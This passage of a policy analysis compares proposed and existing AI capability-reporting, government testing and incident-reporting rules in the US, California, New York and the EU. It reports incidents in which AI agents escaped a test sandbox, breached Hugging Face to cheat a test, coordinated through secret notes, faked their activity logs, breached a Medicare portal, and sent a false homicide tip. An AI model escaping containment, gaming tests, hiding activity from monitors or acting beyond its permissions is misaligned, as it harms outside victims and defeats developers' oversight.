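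The fastest reports would come from outside evaluators. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator, which would report to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months. If a new ability led the evaluator to conclude that its earlier approval of the developer's safeguards no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. If it found a failure that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

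Here too, the evaluator reports a failure of safeguards rather than the ability itself. If the developer had securely locked down the hospital-breaking model, the evaluator could approve the safeguards and send no urgent notice. Hospitals would not learn of the ability, even though a less careful company might develop it six months later.

Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill would also let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. Because this power would let officials act on a report, it would make reports more useful to the government but also more frightening to the companies that file them. Unlike Moran, the sponsors do not promise developers that their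 reports will stay out of enforcement cases.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating their own AI safety bill. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that they might introduce it the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. CNA reported that they were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to show that it was taking reasonable precautions and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would have to disclose information only after the Secretary asked, so the duty wouldn't help with abilities that nobody in government suspects.

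The bill did not appear the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for passing anything before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". On 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), they doubted that senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

Anthropic then circulated a draft among lawmakers, and Politico obtained and described it on 16 October. By Politico's account, relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, independent evaluators registered with Commerce would periodically assess a developer and its models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This deadline does not limit how long the assessment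 itself may take.

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk would have to meet the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers themselves would report critical safety incidents to Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. So the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on outsiders to give urgent notice of a dangerous model that has not yet caused an incident. To suspend a model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

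A developer that already tests its models and talks to governments has reason to want a law like this, because it already does most of the work of reporting and the law would make its competitors do it too. A less generous reading, which may also be true, is that Anthropic would rather go before a judge than face another export control. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

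| | Who must report | What they report | To whom and how fast | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule (2024) | Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security, red-team results | BIS, every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | That the model meets the criterion | European Commission, within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
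| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that Commerce designates | Dangerous abilities, attempts to escape control, weight theft, near-misses | Commerce, within 7 days; Commerce tells Congress of the gravest within 48 hours | $2 million per violation per day | In House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, developers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents; larger developers also summarise internal risks | Commerce, within 72 hours of an incident and every three months for summaries | $1 million per violation per day | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
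| FRONTIER Act, evaluators | Licensed evaluators of the largest developers | Safeguards that no longer suffice; imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce, within 7 days; 72 hours if imminent | Loss of licence | As above |
| Senate proposal | Developers, on request | Evidence of reasonable precautions | Commerce, no deadline known | Unknown | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators; developers for incidents | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage; critical safety incidents | Commerce; evaluators within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Unknown | Private draft |

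### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which makes a federal duty more likely but far from certain. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Supporters will need either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans to override his veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present.

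Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce both House bills. Moran's bill had no co-sponsors when it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), but he now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

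Lau and colleagues write that, according to Politico, Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also preserve stricter state laws, including their reporting rules, which the July bill would have overridden. None of these changes would clearly require a developer to report a new cyber or weapons ability. A policy framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, goes further in one respect by listing "dangerous cyber capabilities" among the things developers must promptly report.

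On 4 December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* listed mandatory incident reporting among the leading proposals but found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship, said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

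### Burden and competition with China

Opponents of a duty say it would slow American companies, protect the biggest ones and help China. When Biden signed his order in 2023, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, predicted that it would keep new companies out of the market. The Trump White House dropped the order in 2025, saying its requirements were burdensome and threatened American technological leadership. That October, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and blamed it for state rules that he thought were damaging startups.

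Trump was blunter on 14 September 2026. After several AI executives called for a slower pace, he wrote that strong regulation would drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* The same day, CNA reported, he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He was responding to calls for a slowdown and general oversight, and his own task force is considering mandatory incident reports. But Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February his staff told Utah lawmakers they were "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans and incident reports.

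Under existing rules, public companies must disclose a cyberattack on themselves within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that lies about safety, as CNA explains. But neither rule makes a developer report what it finds in a private test. The June export controls show that the government can act once it knows of a problem, but not that it will find out in time.

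Supporters point to thresholds when critics say a reporting duty would burden small companies. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to heavy spending on AI research so that smaller innovators can keep working. The spending threshold does apply to the audits and quarterly summaries, but the 72-hour duty covers anyone who trains a large enough model, though few small companies can afford to. Moran's bill has no spending threshold and can cover a company that only modifies someone else's model. The government may have good reason to hear from a small team that fine-tunes an open-weight model on virus data, but the paperwork would burden that team far more than it would burden Google.

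Industry also objects to some things that a reporting duty need not include. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act drew complaints about its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A rule that only required developers to report what they already knew would cost them much less. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, worries most about conflicting state requirements and their cost to smaller businesses. He wants a consistent national approach, which a federal duty could provide.

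Whether a duty to report would hurt American companies in competition with China depends on what happens after the report. A confidential notice takes some staff time and does not by itself delay a release. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that Moran's bill would give the government a "reliable window" into dangerous abilities without dictating how companies innovate, and would extend the American lead. The competitive harm would come from a leak, or from an agency halting the model in response to the report while Chinese developers carry on. The objection therefore applies more to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than to the notice alone, though a company may not trust the two to stay separate. LawAI replies that officials already intervene without a statute, and it regards the sudden controls on Fable as a reason for Congress to write a proper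 framework, which companies could at least plan around.

A Chinese developer is also unlikely to file reports with the US Commerce Department, whatever the law requires. If American models reached a dangerous ability first, American reports would still help by showing defenders what to expect from Chinese models later. If a Chinese model reached it first, the duty would produce no warning.

A duty to report could discourage developers from testing their models. This drawback ought to worry supporters most, though opponents seldom mention it. Moran's bill requires a developer to report what it knows or reasonably believes, but it does not require anyone to test. A company could avoid both the report and the daily penalty by not looking too hard for dangerous abilities, and a more severe penalty for hiding results would strengthen the temptation not to test. The EU's law and the FRONTIER Act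 reduce this problem by making the largest developers assess their models, but that requires the heavier regulation that industry objects to.

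## The case for government testing instead of waiting for reports

If a developer would rather not look for dangerous abilities, the government could look for them itself. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said in a television interview on 12 October 2026 that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", MeriTalk reports.

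Even an honest developer can fail to warn officials in time. Its testers may miss a dangerous ability because they lack the skill or classified knowledge to recognise it. They may find the ability but define danger so narrowly that they exclude a model that needs a little human help to reach a hospital's files. Or they may report late because the developer wants to be certain before sending officials a finding that could delay a launch. Hiring private evaluators solves only part of this. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that these evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

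Government testers can also compare companies. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls with dummies inside before they publish the data and set national standards. An agency that ran the replica hospital test on every leading model could tell defenders whether the second-best developer was a month or a year behind, which no single company can do.

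### The executive order of June 2026

The closest the United States has come to such a system is Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a process, which the text on the White House website lays out roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still developing is a "covered frontier model".
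2. Agencies assess the model with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether the model has reached the threshold, which is also classified.
3. If it has, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

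The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. If this worked, some hospitals could use the model that broke into the replica to find their own weaknesses before criminals had anything like it. But the order doesn't require anyone to warn the hospitals that aren't chosen.

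Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and a legal analysis on Mondaq describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order in late May. Trump said he disliked parts of it and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. The White House never released that draft.

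Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It treats the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory system that Congress might one day want, and as a stronger foundation than Biden's order. This view has some merit, because Biden's reporting rule relied on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do, while a good benchmark would measure the ability directly.

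### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but have not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said these companies had not seen the details when officials called a meeting on 4 August to explain them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

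The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so the White House could publish the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies were to receive the details. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders therefore know that the framework is supposed to include rules on confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property, but not what those rules are. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,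 wrote that nobody outside could establish which models it covers.

### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

The Commerce Department was testing models well before the order. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and now has "super intelligence" in its title. In August 2024 it signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI setting terms for access to each company's major new models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda cover access before and after public release but are not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

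In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the agreements let it test models with reduced safeguards, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*, which relays NIST's announcement. Testers need reduced safeguards to find dangerous capabilities, because when the public version refuses a request, they learn that the refusals work but not what the model could do without them.

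CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. In June the White House told the centre to stop publishing its reviews while agencies put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear this will let politicians soften findings to please the industry, though others think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

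The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse, but it too relies on developers to give it models before release. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to do so, then dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). So even a well-funded institute can lose early access if another government asks companies to withhold their models.

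It is less clear what UK AISI's testers send to developers and ministers before they publish. That information matters more for early warning than the published results do, because developers can still change their plans and ministers can start preparing.

### How voluntary the access is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release them widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. The centre, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that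 a president can now hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's without explaining either decision. OpenAI complied but, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

Informal pressure is a poor way to get early warnings, even if it gets access. It works best on large companies with government contracts or products to protect. A small developer that plans to publish its weights has less to lose by refusing access, and nobody can recall its model after release. Pressure may also make companies hand models over later. The order allows access for "up to" 30 days, with no minimum, so a developer that fears another Fable could offer three days and still comply.

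Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want Congress to make the review compulsory. Under their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, developers would have to give the NSA access before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate it and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill would cover help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. It would also require developers to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, so it would combine a test with something close to a capability report.

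### What the test can miss

The June order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the pathogen-design tool in IAPS's biological scenario could be extremely dangerous and still fall below the threshold. CAISI might discover the danger under its own agreements, which concern national security more broadly, but its finding would not make the tool a covered frontier model.

A test also examines only one version of a model. After the NSA has finished, the developer may train the model further or connect it to tools that give it new abilities. The test may come too late as well. Thirty days before a company shows a model to partners, its own staff may already have used it for months, and a thief could have stolen the weights during that time.

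Another difficulty is that many tests of agents check only whether the agent finished the task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a test might confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. A test of the replica hospital that checked only whether the model reached the file would miss an attempt to get out of the replica.

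### Who checks the threshold

Nobody outside a small group can tell whether the NSA has set the threshold correctly. If it is too high, dangerous models will pass as ordinary ones, and if it is too low, testers will spend their 30 days on models that don't need testing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners are, or the reasoning behind any result. The Next Web likewise objects that companies cannot publicly challenge an unpublished standard.

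Some of this secrecy is sensible. Developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of what worries the NSA would help an attacker. These reasons justify hiding the test itself, but they hardly apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. The NSA's director currently helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, although the NSA has its own interest in breaking into networks. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint research centres that already hold government contracts and have secure buildings, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still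 make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra time this takes is a problem when the whole window is 30 days, but the centres could do much of the checking before any particular model arrived.

### What reports add to tests

Many of these weaknesses are reasons to combine testing with reports rather than to give up testing. A developer's staff can report much that a visiting tester does not see. They can see an ability appear suddenly halfway through training, months before there is a finished model to submit. They know which skills came first, how much additional training made the difference, and what the model did when engineers left it working overnight on the company's own systems.

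LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants governments to see more of such internal use and to require incident reports, because he considers voluntary reports insufficient. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices in which they ask for some of this information. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies are particularly interested in unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and they invite developers to tell CAISI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses during training and evaluation. A developer that found a new ability without any such event would have nothing to share under these practices.

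Testing also makes reports more useful, because officials can check them, whether they are alarming or reassuring. It gives developers more reason to report, too. In the earlier example, reporting would cost the developer $45 million after benefits. Suppose the developer would be fined $200 million for staying silent for 100 days, but only if the government found out. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected fine is $2 million, and a developer that considers only money stays silent. If government testing raises the chance to 50%, the expected fine is $100 million, and the developer reports. This works only if the law requires reporting and the tests can find what the developer found.

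Outside evaluators could narrow the gap between what testers and company staff can see. In November OpenAI agreed to give four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to material such as unfinished versions of its models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine safeguards on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. This access is much deeper than a 30-day look at a finished model, but OpenAI grants it and can limit it. The White House is also relying on such arrangements. On 3 December it announced that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).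 The companies will choose and pay the auditors.

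## The case for reporting incidents rather than capabilities

Capability reports and government tests both depend on someone judging an ability to be dangerous. Supporters of incident reporting would base the legal duty to report on events instead, because people can usually establish whether and when an event happened. Two experts could argue at length about whether the model in the replica hospital was dangerous enough to report, but they would have much less to argue about if it had broken into a real one.

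Incidents are also more likely than capabilities to be noticed by people outside the developer. A developer may be the only one who knows what its unreleased model can do, so it can keep quiet or avoid finding out. A break-in leaves traces on somebody else's computers, and the victim can report it even if the developer doesn't. The victim also needs to know about the break-in to take steps such as changing passwords and fixing the vulnerability.

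Over time, incident reports also give officials firmer evidence than forecasts. Hoefer argues that one strange event is easy to dismiss, but a collection of them shows which controls keep failing and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, adds that reports can reveal new risks and help insurers price them. It defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. But it found no agreed definition as of July 2025, and legislators have since adopted much narrower ones.

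### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four things count:

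- someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

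Catastrophic risk has the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion. The first three items therefore require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the hospital-breaking model, the developer would have nothing to report under this definition until somebody got hurt.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The ordinary report is short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation. Members of the public can also file reports.

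SB 53 provides one way to report a danger before it causes an incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could reveal a dangerous capability, but perhaps months after the company found it.

The legislature seems to have hoped for more from incident reports. It wrote in the law's findings that they would help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerged that might threaten the public. But there is no critical safety incident to report if a capability has hurt nobody and the model has deceived nobody. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a first step that relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while officials check their claims. The paper argues that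 California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that New York uses essentially California's definition, as does an Illinois law that takes effect at the same time. They know of no case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment that clearly met that definition, and the shorter deadline doesn't apply to cases that fall outside it.

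California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Fischer and Presta summarise the definition as covering death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as well.

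The version of the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights or property. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

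This system covers more incidents than California's because an incident can qualify without an injury or a billion-dollar loss. It still doesn't cover the replica hospital test, in which no real hospital lost anything.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards because the test was supposed to run in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. They then used other flaws and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where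 they could leave one another secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack.

Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It was the same kind of accident as in the replica hospital example, with a real company as the target.

OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May. Its technical report dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it to the test. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. The victim gave the first public warning, which supports the argument that incidents are harder to hide than capabilities.

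California's law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There were no reported injuries and no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the first three items on the list are easy to rule out.

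The fourth is harder to dismiss because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Officials could still conclude that the deception didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but they would first have to judge how dangerous the models were, which is the kind of judgement that incident reporting was supposed to avoid.

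OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, though Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the AI Act required this. The breach arguably fell outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure or serious property damage. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A vague duty with an active regulator therefore achieved more than a precise duty that excluded the breach.

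Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, learned more, but on OpenAI's terms. They examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May, and agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026). According to Diario TI, it wanted developers to watch during training and evaluation for models getting around other companies' security. This would help, because a developer that doesn't monitor its models will discover few incidents. But a duty to monitor would not by itself make another Hugging Face breach count as a critical safety incident.

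### Delays before and after detection

Hoefer points out that a reporting deadline can run from different moments. Two other cases from 2026 show how much depends on the choice:

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia police | An Anthropic model sends a false homicide tip on 18 July | Late September, 72 days later | Early October |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal | Roughly 54 days later | 84 days after the breach |

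The 72-day and 84-day figures come from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. The detection figure for Medicare is an estimate. It subtracts the month that OpenAI, according to Fischer and Presta, waited after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

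If the law had covered the breach, a deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have eliminated most of that month's delay, and a 15-day deadline about half. Neither would have shortened the Philadelphia delay much, because most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A developer that reports within a few days of discovering an incident can meet California's deadline however long the incident went unnoticed. Counting from the incident itself would be unfair to a company that had no way of knowing about it. A better remedy is to require reasonable monitoring and ask for all three dates in the report, so that officials can see which companies are slow to notice incidents.

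### Washington's response in October

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October to recommend how the government should oversee AI. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

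The task force, which Trump set up himself, has no statutory authority. No federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so ignoring the demand would not in itself be illegal. A developer that did so would still be taking a risk, as the export controls on Fable show. The demand is also vague about basic terms, so a company can't easily tell whether "immediately" means an hour or a week, or whether it must report every jailbreak.

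The process Emil Michael is designing may address some of this. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Clayton also wants companies to talk candidly with officials about new developments and emerging risks, MeriTalk reports. Those talks could cover dangerous capabilities, though he did not describe them as a requirement.

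The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the day after that meeting are much more precise. Their definition of a control incident doesn't require an injury or an outside victim, so an agent that broke its operator's limits without being told to could qualify even if it never left the company's computers. The Hugging Face breach was both a control incident, because an AI system was the source, and an ordinary cybersecurity incident, because a computer system was the target.

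The ten practices also cover what a useful report requires. The National Law Review explains that developers should:

- preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions and rejected actions as far as an investigation needs them;
- keep time-stamped logs that nobody can quietly alter;
- have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family;
- tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through on the way to its target;
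- meet any legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily tell the NSA and CAISI (now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) what the agent did without permission and why.

The agencies ask for an explanation as well as a description because other developers can do little with a report that "an agent broke into a server." They need to know whether the agent exploited an unknown flaw, found a password left in a file, or misunderstood the task. NIST plans further guidance on logs and evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

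These practices set no penalty, and the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The Mitiga executive complains that none of the victims was training or evaluating agents when an agent reached it. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The definition also largely leaves out break-ins that an outsider tricks an agent into committing. A hospital would care just as much about those, so a mandatory system would need to cover them somewhere.

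### GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, proposed seven changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. Two would require developers to also report near-misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. California's form already has a question about whether an incident involved internal use, but the Hugging Face event didn't meet the definition of an incident, so no one reached that question.

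Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. The EU doesn't require an investigation even when it receives a report, and the Hugging Face investigation shows why a voluntary arrangement isn't enough. If the company sets the dates and the questions, investigators may learn a great deal about what the agents did without learning much about whether the company should have stopped them.

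Two more recommendations are to require developers to preserve specified data and to create more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it. In July, several days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might never have found out whose agents were responsible.

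After an incident, developers would have to make a plan to fix the failure. Someone would check that they carried it out and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. Finally, Kara proposes trying out safe harbours, which limit the legal risk of reporting early and candidly.

These changes would make incident reports more useful, but they would also make the trigger less clear-cut. It is easy to establish that somebody died, but much harder to agree that a near-miss was "sufficiently serious" to need an investigation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that mixing up information sharing, incident reporting and incident response can produce rules that are too broad to act on or too narrow to allow real oversight. California's definition is too narrow, while a duty to report every close call could be too broad.

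### Warnings that arrive too late

The main objection to relying on incident reports is that nobody reports a danger until it has caused an incident. A warning in June would have been more useful to Hugging Face than an explanation in July. If hospitals learn of a new hacking ability because a model has already used it on one of them, they have all lost the lead time that a capability report was supposed to give them, and the hospital that was attacked has also been harmed.

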